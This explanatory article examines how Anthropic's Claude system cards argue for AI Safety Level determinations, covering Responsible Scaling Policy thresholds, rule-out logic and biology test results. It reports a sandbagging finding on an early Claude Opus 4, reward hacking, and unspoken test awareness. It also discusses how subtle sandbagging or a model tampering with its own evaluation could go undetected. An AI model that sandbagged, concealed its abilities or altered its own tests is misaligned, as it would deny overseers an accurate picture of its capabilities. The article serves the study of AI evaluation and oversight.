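# How Claude system cards justify AI Safety Level determinations

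## AI Safety Levels, capability thresholds and who decides

Anthropic, an American company, develops the Claude family of large language models. With each new Claude model it publishes a system card, which describes how the company trained the model, which tests it ran before release and what those tests found. A card covers many subjects, from coding ability to how the model handles distressed users. In one part, Anthropic gives its reasons for believing that the safeguards around the model are strong enough for what the model can do. In the cards it issued up to early 2026, Anthropic used this reasoning to determine which AI Safety Level (ASL) of safeguards the model needed, in practice level 2 or level 3.

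AI Safety Levels (ASLs) are part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which dates from September 2023. Anthropic (2026) called the policy a voluntary framework for mitigating catastrophic risks from AI systems when it announced the third version. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives existential threats and the fundamental destabilisation of global systems as examples of such risks, while misinformation, fraud and hateful content fall under the company's separate Usage Policy. An ASL determination therefore concerns a short list of catastrophic outcomes, not whether a model is safe in the everyday sense.

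Most of the relevant determinations fell under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which was in force from 14 May 2025 until the rewrite of 24 February 2026. The policy defines an ASL Standard as a set of technical and operational measures for safely training and deploying frontier models, meaning the most capable models of the day. Each ASL Standard consists of a Deployment Standard and a Security Standard. The Deployment Standard covers how people use the model, including Anthropic's own employees. The Security Standard covers the protection of the model itself, especially its weights, which are the numerical parameters that training produces. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards.

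People often use "ASL-3 model" as shorthand for a model that Anthropic deploys under ASL-3 safeguards. Version 1.0 of the policy applied the term "ASL" to models as well as safeguards, but Anthropic dropped that usage in version 2.0, in October 2024. Under the old usage, calling a model ASL-3 described how dangerous it was. Now the term describes only the precautions Anthropic has taken, and the company can take them without knowing whether the model requires them, as it did with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

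### What ASL-2 and ASL-3 protect against

ASL-2 is the baseline, and every Claude model ran under it when version 2.2 took effect. The ASL-2 deployment measures are meant to make misuse less common. Anthropic trains the model to refuse harmful requests, enforces its usage rules, runs automated detection of abuse and pays outsiders who find a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that defeats the refusals across a wide range of questions. The security measures, such as physical security and supplier reviews, are meant to stop most opportunistic attackers.

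ASL-3 assumes more determined attackers. For deployment, Anthropic must show that its safeguards withstand persistent attempts to misuse the capability that caused the concern. It needs several layers of defence, so that one can stop a request that another misses, and a way to find and fix jailbreaks quickly. It must also show through red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker, that people with realistic access and resources are highly unlikely to "consistently" extract information that "greatly" increases their ability to cause catastrophe, compared with the other tools they have. Because of those two adverbs, a single successful jailbreak would not put Anthropic in breach of the standard.

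The ASL-3 security standard covers criminal hacker groups, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, hacktivists, the company's own employees and state-sponsored programmes that attack broadly without singling out a target. It excludes state programmes that target Anthropic specifically and roughly ten non-state groups with state-level resources. Version 2.2 also excluded insiders who have, or can request, access to the systems that process model weights, and any insiders compromised by a state. Previously, the policy excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised. In the changelog, Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that the weapons threat behind ASL-3 involves large numbers of people gaining access to an unguarded model, which is more likely to result from a universal jailbreak than from theft. Anthropic gives no estimate there to support this claim, and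 a thief who published the weights would also give many people access to an unguarded model.

### The thresholds

A model moves from one standard to the next when it reaches a capability threshold, a preset level of ability at which the existing safeguards no longer suffice. The policy specifies the safeguards each threshold requires. Version 2.2 has four thresholds, two for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and two for AI research and development (AI R&D).

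| Threshold | Ability that triggers it | Safeguards it requires |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | Significantly helping people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain CBRN weapons and deploy them | ASL-3 Deployment Standard and ASL-3 Security Standard |
| CBRN-4 | Substantially uplifting the weapons development of moderately resourced state programmes that already have expert teams | Expected to be the ASL-4 Deployment and Security Standards, whose contents Anthropic had yet to specify |
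| AI R&D-4 | Fully automating the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 Security Standard, plus a written case that Anthropic has reduced the risks from models with misaligned goals to acceptable levels |
| AI R&D-5 | Dramatically accelerating the rate of effective scaling, that is, the pace at which more computing power and better algorithms together improve models | At least the ASL-4 Security Standard, and probably a written case as for AI R&D-4 |

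The number in a threshold's name does not reliably indicate which standard it triggers. AI R&D-4 requires ASL-3 security but no change to the Deployment Standard, because the concern is a model that pursues its own goals inside the company, and better filtering of customers' questions would do little about that. CBRN-3 requires both the ASL-3 Security and Deployment Standards, because Anthropic reasons that a model at this threshold could greatly increase the number of people able to cause mass harm, with no clear reason to expect a matching improvement in defences.

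Both CBRN definitions depend on words of degree, "significantly" and "substantially", and much of the argument in the cards is about what test score would count as either. A weakness of the upper thresholds is that a model that crossed CBRN-4 in 2025 would have triggered standards that nobody had written. Anthropic had once committed to defining the tests for each level by the time it developed models of the level below. It withdrew that commitment in version 2.1, arguing that dangerous abilities do not naturally arrive in discrete groups, and promised instead to reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

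The policy also sets a checkpoint for AI research, well below AI R&D-4. A model reaches it if it can complete, without human help, a wide range of software engineering tasks that take two to eight hours. If a model falls short, Anthropic considers both AI R&D thresholds ruled out. If a model reaches the checkpoint, its safeguards don't automatically change, but Anthropic must start testing for the thresholds themselves and aim to have ASL-3 security in place or nearly so. The checkpoint replaced a stricter rule in version 1.0, under which signs of "autonomous replication and adaptation", roughly a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running, would have been enough to trigger stronger safeguards. By version 2.0 Anthropic had concluded that such abilities, at the levels it had first considered, did not call for ASL-3. The 2026 versions of the policy set a new threshold for automated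 research. Zinner (2026) reported in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic declared this threshold met in a filing of 10 November 2026.

Cyber attacks have no formal threshold. Anthropic lists "cyber operations", which includes finding unknown software flaws and orchestrating large network intrusions, as an ability that needs continuing assessment and may one day need stronger safeguards. It is waiting because defenders can use the same skills, so by the time models have them there may be evidence that a higher standard is unnecessary. The cards report many cyber results, but none can by itself change a model's ASL. The thresholds in version 3.4 also leave out cyber. Persuasion is not among the abilities under assessment because Anthropic considered it too poorly understood for a commitment.

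### The assessment, step by step

Under version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic named its dangerous-capability tests in advance, and the board of directors approved them. Version 2.0 instead requires the company to make an affirmative case, for each model that needs full testing, that the model is far enough below the thresholds. Anthropic said it made the change because tests chosen in advance may miss new risks or be stricter than the real danger warrants, and because the best tests change too often for a board to approve each one. These reasons are fair, but outsiders must now judge whether an argument is sound rather than check a result against a fixed pass mark, which is why the quality of the reasoning in the cards matters so much.

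The procedure in version 2.2 begins with a preliminary assessment of whether a model is "notably more capable" than the last model that went through full testing. If it is, it needs full testing too. Anthropic counts a model as notably more capable if it shows at least a fourfold increase in effective compute on automated tests in the risky subject areas, or if six months' worth of improvements in finetuning and other ways of drawing out a model's ability have accumulated. A model that meets neither condition needs no further tests unless the Responsible Scaling Officer, the member of staff in charge of the policy, decides to order full testing.

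Effective compute expresses better performance as if it all came from more training compute. If a new model does as well on the relevant tasks as the old one would have done with *K* times the training compute, its effective compute is *K* times greater. Gains in hardware and algorithms multiply, so a model with twice the training compute and training methods that are twice as efficient has four times the effective compute, which is enough to reach the threshold. Anthropic concedes that how to measure effective compute is an open research question. It has no measure for improvements made after the main training run, so the second condition counts months instead.

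Then comes the comprehensive assessment. Anthropic has to show that the model is unlikely to reach any threshold unless there are surprising advances in techniques that a moderately resourced group could apply to it. Anthropic breaks this showing into four parts:

- **Threat models.** The company must map the likeliest and most serious routes to harm (who the actors are, how they would proceed, at which points they would need the model's help) and make a compelling case that it has left no substantial route untested.
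- **Evaluations.** Tests must give strong evidence that the model lacks the necessary skills. Staff must explain why the tests came out as they did, and check that a low score reflects the model and not a faulty test.
- **Elicitation.** Testers must try to get out of the model what a realistic attacker could get out of it, with expert prompting, software tools and additional training. Because an attacker might jailbreak the model or steal it, they must test versions without harmlessness training, which would otherwise refuse and so hide what they know.
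- **Forecasting.** Since months will pass before the next full assessment, staff must estimate, informally, how much the scores will rise in the meantime.

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy specified that elicitation should use 1% of the compute and that testing should leave a sixfold safety buffer below the danger level. Anthropic removed both numbers in version 2.0, saying that the science of evaluation was too immature for anyone to know what buffer is right.

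How far the procedure can be relied on depends partly on how well Anthropic has followed it. On its policy page, Anthropic listed four ways it had fallen short of the letter of version 1.0 in the first year. It finished one round of evaluations three days late, and it changed its autonomy test without updating the policy. Some evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In one domain, the tests were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic judged the risk minimal in every case, which is plausible for the models of 2024. But it responded to three of the four by changing the text of the policy. It responded to the elicitation gap by changing only its practice, introducing a system to track such gaps. The elicitation gap is also the most serious of the four, because a test that fails to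 draw out a model's ability can make a dangerous model look harmless.

If testing allows Anthropic to show that the model is sufficiently far below the capability thresholds, it keeps the ASL-2 Standard. If Anthropic cannot show this, it undertakes to act as though the model had crossed them. On paper, uncertainty therefore counts towards stronger safeguards. According to a footnote in the policy, there may be a substantial period in which models are not demonstrably close to a threshold, but Anthropic cannot rule the risk out to its own satisfaction and chooses to upgrade its safeguards. For a model just below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer may also restrict further training until ASL-3 measures are ready.

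An upgrade to ASL-3 requires two further assessments, which run in parallel. In the safeguards assessment, Anthropic documents its ASL-3 measures and argues that they meet the standard. It must reapprove the measures at least once a year. The follow-up capability assessment repeats the comprehensive assessment one level up. To deploy a model under ASL-3, Anthropic must show that the model is far enough from the thresholds that would require ASL-4. For Claude Opus 4 and its successors, Anthropic therefore needed the same form of argument it had used to keep earlier models at ASL-2, but it had to rule out more dangerous capabilities.

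If the safeguards are not ready, Anthropic may use interim measures that give the same assurance, such as blocking answers in a dangerous field or sending those questions to a weaker model. Failing that, the policy calls for withdrawing the model or, if the weakness is in security, deleting its weights. The company must also pause training of any model of comparable or greater ability until ASL-3 security is in place. Anthropic expected that it would rarely need the harsher steps.

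### Who writes, who criticises and who decides

The process centres on the capability report, an internal paper that gathers the evidence and recommends a decision. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, writes the report. Another internal group, the Alignment Stress Testing team, then critiques its evidence and reasoning. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive the report and the critique, and together make what Anthropic calls "the ultimate determination". Before the company proceeds with a release, they share the decision, the report and any feedback with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees hold no financial stake in Anthropic and select some of its directors.

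Under version 2.2, the company informs the board and the Trust of an ordinary determination but does not need their consent. It says it will generally ask outside experts for their views to improve its methods later, and will "likely" do so before deciding high-stakes issues. The Responsible Scaling Officer approves releases, oversees how the company carries out the policy and also makes the judgement calls on what the policy means. Staff see summaries of the reports, a smaller group sees nearly complete versions, and employees can report suspected breaches anonymously. These checks are internal, and everyone with the power to decide works for the company seeking to release the model.

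Version 3.4 changes this in part. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still normally decide, but the board and the Trust must explicitly approve a decision to go ahead if it relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks. The Trust can also demand an external review. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, welcomed the new reports that came with version 3.0 as a gain in transparency, though its *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* adds that they still rely largely on self-reporting. The system cards rely on it at least as much.

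Anthropic tests several snapshots of a model saved at different stages of training, including early ones, helpful-only versions without harmlessness training, and release candidates. Their scores can differ noticeably. For the capability report, Anthropic cautiously uses the best score any snapshot reached, so that a weak result from one version doesn't hide an ability that another has. The system card mostly shows the final model's results, which is less helpful to readers because a published score may be lower than the one the decision-makers saw. Even if that score is comfortably below a limit, another snapshot may have exceeded it.

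### Versions of the policy

A card applies the policy of its day, and its argument makes sense only against that version. The changelog that Anthropic attaches to version 3.4 gives the following sequence, by date of effect:

- **19 September 2023, version 1.0:** first issue.
- **15 October 2024, version 2.0:** limits "ASL" to safeguards, introduces capability thresholds and replaces prespecified tests with an affirmative case.
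- **31 March 2025, version 2.1:** adds CBRN-4 and splits the AI R&D threshold in two.
- **14 May 2025, version 2.2:** excludes sophisticated and state-compromised insiders from the scope of ASL-3 security.
- **24 February 2026, version 3.0:** rewrites the policy around Risk Reports and published safety roadmaps.
- **2 April 2026, version 3.1:** clarifies the threshold for automated research and states that Anthropic may pause development even where the policy does not require it.
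- **29 April 2026, version 3.2:** lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request external reviews and approve the choice of reviewers.
- **26 May 2026, version 3.3:** revises the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.
- **8 July 2026, version 3.4:** revises the threshold for automated research again and requires Anthropic to disclose when it redacts a public Risk Report.

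## The logic of ruling a dangerous capability out or in

Anthropic can't safely let someone try to build a biological weapon with a model's help, so it tests the model on safer substitutes, such as questions about laboratory protocols. It infers from the scores whether the model has reached a capability threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 divides these tests into two kinds. In a rule-out evaluation, Anthropic concludes that a model is below the threshold if it misses certain performance targets. A rule-in evaluation is meant to identify a model that has crossed the threshold. It is harder to run because it sets a higher bar, requires consistent performance and typically involves a trial with people. Most of the tests in the card are rule-outs.

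### Two arguments and what they assume

A rule-out, written as an argument, runs:

1. A model with the dangerous capability would pass this test.
2. This model failed the test.
3. So this model lacks the capability.

A rule-in runs:

1. Only a model with the dangerous capability would pass this test.
2. This model passed the test.
3. So this model has the capability.

The rule-out and rule-in arguments are both valid, meaning that their conclusions are true if their premises are. Almost all the disagreement is over the first premise, which is that passing a given test is necessary for the capability (in a rule-out) or sufficient for it (in a rule-in). Few tests meet both conditions. Someone who can't swim one length of a pool can't swim the English Channel, so a pool length is a good rule-out test, but completing it is very little evidence that someone could cross the Channel. A 30-kilometre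 lake swim would be good evidence, but a swimmer who gave up halfway on a bad day might still be able to cross. A model can likewise pass a rule-out test without having the dangerous capability, or fail a rule-in test despite having it.

Ruling a capability out assumes that a dangerous model would pass the test. This holds only if every route to the harm requires the skill that the test measures, and if a model that has the skill displays it during the test, which is the purpose of elicitation. Poor elicitation matters less when ruling a capability in, because a model that passes has shown the skill, unless it passed for the wrong reason. For example, Anthropic found that models could score very highly on one set of computational biology tasks by looking up or remembering published results, although the tasks were meant to measure sustained reasoning and skill with specialist tools.

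Safety engineers have long made arguments of this type in safety cases, which use structured reasoning and evidence to show that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). *Safety Cases* (2024), in which Clymer and colleagues adapt the idea to advanced AI, calls the rule-out an "inability argument" because it claims that the system is too weak to cause the harm even with every restriction removed. Clymer and colleagues say that for this argument to hold, testers must find the strategies that could lead to the harm about as well as real attackers would. Testers must then design "proxy tasks" that any system able to carry out those strategies could do, and show that the model can't do them even after training on them. They must also show that the model will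 remain unable to cause the harm for as long as people are using it.

The four requirements in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy (threat models, evaluations, elicitation and forecasts) closely match these steps, except on elicitation. Clymer and colleagues want the developer to fine-tune the model (train it further) on human demonstrations of the proxy tasks. Anthropic commits to basic fine-tuning for following instructions, using tools and refusing less. Beyond that, it promises only to "consider" what a realistic attacker's other techniques might add.

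*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how a weak step in an argument can be easy to miss. In one example, a model fails a set of tasks in finding software flaws. The developer can conclude that the model is bad at finding software flaws in general only if the tasks and test conditions resemble real attacks. The template states that assumption as a separate "side-claim", and lists "defeaters", the ways in which the evidence might fail to support a claim. In the Claude 4 card, Anthropic gives the rationale and pass mark of each test in prose, so readers have to work out the side-claims themselves. Anthropic does openly acknowledge uncertainty about one of the largest, saying it is not sure how help measured in a test translates into help in the real world.

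### The middle zone and the burden of proof

A good test for ruling a capability out is seldom a good test for ruling it in, so some scores support neither conclusion. Anthropic set two thresholds for two long virology tasks in the Claude 4 card. A score below 50% rules the model out, a score above 80% rules it in for ASL-3, and a score in between calls for more evaluation. A trial of how much the model helps people had a similar gap. Anthropic considered the risk acceptable if the model improved participants' scores by a factor of 2.8 or less, and significantly higher at a factor of 5 or more.

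Claude Sonnet 4 scored between the rule-out and rule-in thresholds on both virology tasks. Anthropic noted that the model remained below the rule-in threshold, but only a score below the rule-out threshold would have ruled the capability out. Anthropic therefore had to base the model's ASL-2 status on other evidence, such as expert red-teaming and the trial with human participants.

A dangerous capability can remain neither ruled in nor ruled out for a long time, but Anthropic has to choose safeguards before releasing the model. Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic treats a model as having crossed the capability threshold unless it can show that the model is sufficiently far below the threshold. Anthropic therefore applied ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without evidence it considered decisive that the model had crossed it.

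The rule also gives a company more reason to test well. A company that tests badly has not made its case and must upgrade, whereas without the rule it would find nothing alarming and carry on. How much protection this gives depends on what counts as making the case. The policy requires "strong evidence" and a "compelling case" but sets no level of confidence.

Anthropic's *System Card* (February 2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 concluded that the model did not cross CBRN-4, the threshold for substantial help to state weapons programmes, while admitting "a substantial degree of uncertainty about the rule-out". It reached this conclusion mainly because experts got slightly less help from the model than from its predecessor, and because the model still made errors that would have ruined the work. A strict reader could object that the policy requires Anthropic to treat the threshold as crossed when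 there is substantial uncertainty. That objection seems fair to me given the wording of the rule, though the word "sufficiently" in it leaves Anthropic room to disagree.

### A worked example with invented numbers

How far a test result should move anyone's opinion depends on how often dangerous and safe models would each produce it. All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that before testing there is a 20% probability that a new model is above the threshold, and that 10% of dangerous models and 90% of safe ones would fail a certain rule-out test. Out of 1,000 such models, 200 are dangerous and 800 are safe. The test fails 20 of the dangerous ones and 720 of the safe ones, so of the 740 failures, 20 are dangerous:

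P(dangerous | fail) = (0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 0.027

A failure lowers the probability from 20% to about 3%. The same calculation gives the other rows of the table.

| Result (all numbers invented) | Share of dangerous models with this result | Share of safe models with this result | Probability of danger afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails a good rule-out test | 10% | 90% | about 3% |
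| Fails the same test under weak elicitation | 40% | 90% | 10% |
| Passes the good rule-out test | 90% | 10% | about 69% |
| Passes a saturated test | 99% | 80% | about 24% |
| Passes a hard rule-in test | 30% | 1% | about 88% |
| Fails the hard rule-in test | 70% | 99% | about 15% |

The model fails the test in both cases, but weak elicitation more than triples the remaining risk. If Anthropic kept ASL-2 only for models with less than a 5% probability of danger, only the well-run test would justify ASL-2. The remaining risk also depends on the prior probability of danger. If a more capable model with a prior of 50% failed the well-run test, the probability of danger would still be 10%.

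Most models now pass a saturated test, whether or not they are safe, so a pass raises the probability that a model is unsafe only from 20% to about 24%. Both Claude 4 models exceeded Anthropic's limit on a task of removing near-duplicate lines from a file, and the company declared the test saturated and no longer valid for ruling the capability out. That may well be right, since the task was only a precursor to longer engineering work. But retiring a test removes part of the case for safety, and the burden of proof requires other evidence to replace it. Otherwise, a developer could retire every test its models passed, and no result would ever count against a model.

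In practice nobody can measure the shares in the table, because there is no set of known dangerous models to try a test on. Anthropic often uses human experts as stand-ins for such models and sets the cutoff at their level. This helps, but the average expert score is a poor cutoff for ruling a capability out, because many experts who have the skill score below it. Goemans and colleagues avoid numerical risk thresholds because they believe tying test results to them would suggest more rigour than the field has reached.

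### Under-elicitation

The cards contain good evidence of how much elicitation can change a score. Claude Opus 4.6 did more than twice as well on one AI research task with an experimental scaffold as with Anthropic's standard one. A scaffold is the software that gives a model tools and organises its work. On a separate test of strategic sabotage, Anthropic lost confidence in the results because it judged the same model to be clearly under-elicited. Removing harmlessness training doesn't guarantee the highest score. The ordinary versions of the Claude 4 models outscored the helpful-only ones on one of the virology tasks.

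Testers must also decide which score counts. Claude Opus 4 averaged 0.45 on a set of creative biology questions, but scored 0.81 when Anthropic took the best of 30 attempts at each question. The company relied on the average, reasoning that an attacker could not tell which answer was correct. That would be a safe assumption about a novice, but this test bears on CBRN-4, where the attacker is a state programme whose expert teams might be able to check some of the answers in a laboratory.

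Fine-tuning on the task is a stronger method, but it can also miss an ability. The model may be able to do the task in a way the demonstrations don't show, or the testers may have too few demonstrations. Clymer and colleagues concede that researchers do not yet have a good understanding of when the technique works. A model can also improve after testing. Anthropic says in its policy that it leaves headroom in case someone steals the model or modifies it through the company's fine-tuning products in the following months, but that these effects are very difficult to estimate.

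### Sandbagging and awareness of being tested

Sandbagging is when a model recognises that it is being tested for a dangerous capability and deliberately does worse than it could, for instance to avoid the safeguards that a high score would bring. Apollo Research, which Anthropic hired to test for sabotage, found that an early version of Claude Opus 4 could sandbag when it discovered during a task that a high score would lead to its withdrawal. Anthropic attributed Apollo's findings largely to that version's readiness to follow harmful instructions. Anthropic later reduced this readiness, but had no results from the same tests on the final model.

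Extra tests don't make a rule-out more reliable if dangerous models fail them deliberately. In the invented example, if the model also failed a second good test whose errors were independent of the first's, the probability that it is dangerous would fall from about 3% to about 0.3%. But if every dangerous model that failed the first test had done so on purpose, it would fail the second as well, and the probability would stay at about 3%.

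For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic sampled transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests and reviewed them both by hand and with an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. For several tasks, it also regenerated the model's reasoning after telling the model that nobody would see it. Anthropic found no sign of a strategy to hide abilities. However, on one test about making influenza virus, the helpful-only model planned to give less detailed answers, for reasons of harmlessness, in around 2% of the transcripts that included extended reasoning, so training it not to refuse had evidently not removed all of its reluctance.

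The sandbagging check on Claude Opus 4.6 was larger. Anthropic drew 1,000 transcripts at random from its dangerous-capability tests, covering two partly trained snapshots, the final model and a helpful-only version. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded each transcript for refusal, deliberate inaccuracy, low helpfulness or any sign of considering them, and gave a general score for anything odd or worrying. A researcher then reviewed the grader's responses for every transcript with a sandbagging score above zero or a general score of at least 3 out of 10. Anthropic found no explicit sandbagging.

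A sample of 1,000 is big enough to catch a habit that the model writes down often. It is less suited to catching one confined to a few tasks: spread evenly over 200 tasks, the sample would contain five transcripts of each. Anthropic therefore added a check that does not rely on the model's words. If a model began to hide an ability partway through training, its score should fall from one snapshot to the next. Anthropic looked for tasks on which even a fairly poor run by an earlier snapshot (the 30th percentile) beat a fairly good run by a later one (the 70th percentile). Eight of about 200 tasks met this condition. Anthropic could explain six:

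- Two AI research tasks were close to saturation and prone to reward hacking, in which a model earns points without doing the task as intended.
- Three CBRN tasks showed lower scores because later snapshots refused more, while the helpful-only version scored highly.
- One cyber task suffered from a quirk that appeared only when the model had a short working context.

The other two were CBRN tasks with few refusals, and Anthropic did not clearly understand why the scores had dropped. A "cursory" investigation suggested harmless variation, which is weak reassurance because the check is meant to catch unexplained drops like these. The method would also miss a model that had sandbagged from the earliest snapshot, since its scores would never fall.

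Anthropic acknowledges that subtle sandbagging "could easily go undetected" if the model never puts it into words. It thinks current models are unlikely to sandbag consistently without sometimes writing about it, but is less confident about future ones. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), objects that this assumption would fail just when models became capable enough for it to matter. He suggests comparing dangerous skills with related harmless ones, and investigating if a model is excellent at ordinary molecular biology but oddly poor at the parts relevant to weapons. This would be a useful addition, because a model would have to hide its ability across a whole field to keep its results consistent.

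Anthropic has evidence that a model can recognize a test without saying so. It studied Claude Opus 4.6 in a contrived blackmail scenario using an activation oracle, a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. The oracle's output suggested that the model very often represented the situation as a test, even in transcripts where it never mentioned this. Counting a model's remarks about tests, as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 4 when it found 5 possible cases in 414 transcripts, can therefore understate how often the model recognizes one. Awareness alone does not invalidate a capability test, though, because a model that recognizes a test may try harder, as students usually do in exams.

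To see whether awareness of being tested was lowering scores, Anthropic compared the model's internal activity on prompts that did and did not indicate a test, and used the difference to suppress the "this is a test" signal. This did not significantly change accuracy on two sets of multiple-choice questions on practical biology, and neither did suppressing signals linked to refusal. This is some of the better evidence against sandbagging, because it does not depend on what the model writes. But these were not the tests the policy requires, and in the blackmail scenario a similar intervention left a fairly high rate of unstated awareness of being tested.

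The premise that the model failed the test is also open to doubt because the model helped produce the results. Under time pressure, Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software that was testing it and to analyse the results. A model with hidden aims could in principle tamper with its own scores. Anthropic did not consider this a significant risk because it had found no evidence of such aims, but that finding depends partly on tests. Its AI research assessments are less exposed to sandbagging because the company can also observe how the model performs in its employees' daily work.

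### Comparison with an earlier model

When a test has no obvious pass mark, Anthropic sometimes compares the new model with an earlier one. The creative biology questions had no finished human baseline, so Anthropic treated a score on par with Claude Sonnet 3.7's as weak evidence that a Claude 4 model was below CBRN-4. It did not count the test as a strong rule-out. Anthropic acknowledged that this kind of reasoning can have a "frog-boiling effect", in which gradual changes hide the crossing of an important threshold.

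Suppose, again with invented numbers, that danger begins at a score of 60, the first model scores 40, and testers treat a gain of up to five points as no real change. If each of the next five models gains five points, each will look comparable to the one before, but the fifth will score 65. The margins of error on the real creative biology scores were between 0.08 and 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, wide enough to hide steps of this size.

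Anthropic's policy partly prevents small gains from accumulating across releases without another full round of testing. The preliminary assessment compares a new model with the last fully tested one, which may be several releases old, so small gains add up until they trigger a full round. This stops working if Anthropic also relies on comparison with the previous model in the full round.

Comparing a new model with an older one is safer when the older one is stronger. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, concluded that the model did not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, concluded that the model was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5. Scores cannot gradually rise through a chain of such comparisons. However, any mistake in the stronger model's assessment carries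 over to the newer model's, and a model that is weaker overall may still be better at one dangerous task.

### How long inability arguments can last

Clymer and colleagues rate dangerous-capability tests as strong evidence that developers can gather now, but give them the lowest mark for scalability. They do not expect such tests to carry much weight for systems that could automate half of the cognitive work in a large economy, measured by economic value. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) similarly predicts that early safety cases will probably argue that a system lacks a dangerous capability, but that once systems cross dangerous thresholds, developers will have to argue that the capability won't lead to unacceptable harm.

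Clymer and colleagues illustrate two kinds of safety argument, inability and control, with a diamond that an infant is unable to steal and that an able robber cannot steal from inside a jail. With Claude Opus 4, Anthropic moved from inability to control for CBRN-3. It stopped claiming that the model was too weak to help attackers and argued that the ASL-3 safeguards would keep them from getting that help. It still relied on inability to rule out the need for ASL-4. By February 2026, the inability argument had also become harder to make for AI R&D-4. Claude Opus 4.6 had roughly reached the scores that Anthropic had set for a straightforward rule-out, so the company relied instead on qualitative impressions and a survey of 16 employees.

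## Automated tests of biological knowledge and skill

Seven of the ten tests for weapons risk in the Claude 4 card are automated, meaning that the model works through questions or tasks alone, though people mark the answers in some cases. All seven are about biology, although the CBRN thresholds cover four kinds of weapon. Anthropic concentrates on the risks with the largest consequences, such as pandemics. For chemical weapons, it relied on analysis by the British and American government AI institutes. The US National Nuclear Security Administration assesses Claude on nuclear and radiological weapons and shares only high-level results with Anthropic, which doesn't publish them. Anthropic also keeps some biological thresholds and scores secret because they are sensitive, though it shows the complete assessment to its outside testers.

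### The seven tests in the Claude 4 card

Five of the tests are relevant to CBRN-3 (helping people with basic training), and the creative biology and computational biology tests are relevant to CBRN-4 (helping state programmes). The comparison is with Claude Sonnet 3.7, the previous model.

| Test | Design | Threshold | Scores | Anthropic's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form virology tasks | Two tasks in which a model with software tools plans how to acquire a virus, from design to laboratory protocol | Below 50% rules out, above 80% rules in | Opus 4: 0.83 and 0.72; Sonnet 4: 0.55 and 0.635 | More concern about Opus 4; Sonnet 4 below the rule-in mark |
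| VCT | Multiple-choice questions, with images, on virology laboratory work | Expert average of 22.1% | All three models above it | Saturated |
| Weapons-knowledge questions | 33 open questions on steps towards a biological weapon, marked by experts | As good as experts on 27 questions | Opus 4 and Sonnet 4: 17; Sonnet 3.7: 18 | Well below the threshold, but the marking is unreliable |
| DNA synthesis screening evasion | Designing DNA orders that would work and would also get past suppliers' safety checks, for 10 pathogens | A complete working design for one pathogen that evades several checks | No model managed both halves | No model completed the task |
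| LAB-Bench | Four sets of public multiple-choice questions on laboratory research | Human level on all four | Opus 4 at or above human level on three; Sonnet 4 close to it | Threshold not reached |
| Creative biology | Questions on unusual ways to engineer harmless organisms | No clear pass mark | Opus 4: 0.45; Sonnet 4: 0.37; Sonnet 3.7: 0.41 | Weak evidence against a large gain |
| Short-horizon computational biology | Six tasks of analysis and design with specialist software | A lower and an upper bound for each task | All three models below the lower bound on four tasks | Still far from speeding up such work |

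The two Claude 4 models differ most clearly on the virology tasks. Anthropic developed these tasks with SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, and two contractors, Deloitte and Signature Science. It scored five attempts at each task and reported the best attempt for task 1 and "pass@5" for task 2, which normally counts a success if any of the five attempts succeeds. This generous scoring makes a rule-out more convincing, since a model that still falls below 50% has had five chances, but it also makes the 80% mark easier to reach.

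Each task has two parts, designing genetic sequences and writing laboratory protocols. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025), which it published with Claude Opus 4.1, gives separate scores for them. On task 1, Opus 4 scored 0.98 for sequences and 0.85 for protocols, and on task 2 it scored 0.91 and 0.79. Its overall scores are almost exactly what one gets by multiplying the parts:

0.98 × 0.85 ≈ 0.83

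0.91 × 0.79 ≈ 0.72

The figures for Opus 4.1 fit the same pattern. If the overall score is a product, a model needs about 0.9 on both parts to pass the rule-in mark. A model that scored 0.7 on both would get 0.49 overall, just low enough to be ruled out, even though it is fairly good at each part. The 50% rule-out mark is therefore less strict than it sounds. Most of the improvement from Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 came from sequence design, where scores on task 1 are now close to the maximum. Opus 4's remaining weakness was mainly in the protocols, which are closer to lab work.

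Sonnet 4 scored in the middle zone on both tasks. Opus 4 passed the rule-in mark on task 1 but missed it on task 2. Anthropic doesn't say whether a model must pass the mark on one task or both to count as ruled in. It wrote only that the scores increased its level of concern.

Without the virology tasks, the automated results would give little reason to put Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 under different standards. The models tied on the weapons-knowledge questions, both beat the experts on VCT, and their margins of error overlapped on creative biology. Opus 4 scored higher on LAB-Bench, but neither model met Anthropic's threshold. The human trial and the expert red-teaming also found Opus 4 more dangerous, and the case for treating the models differently depends heavily on those two results.

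### Thresholds set too low and too high

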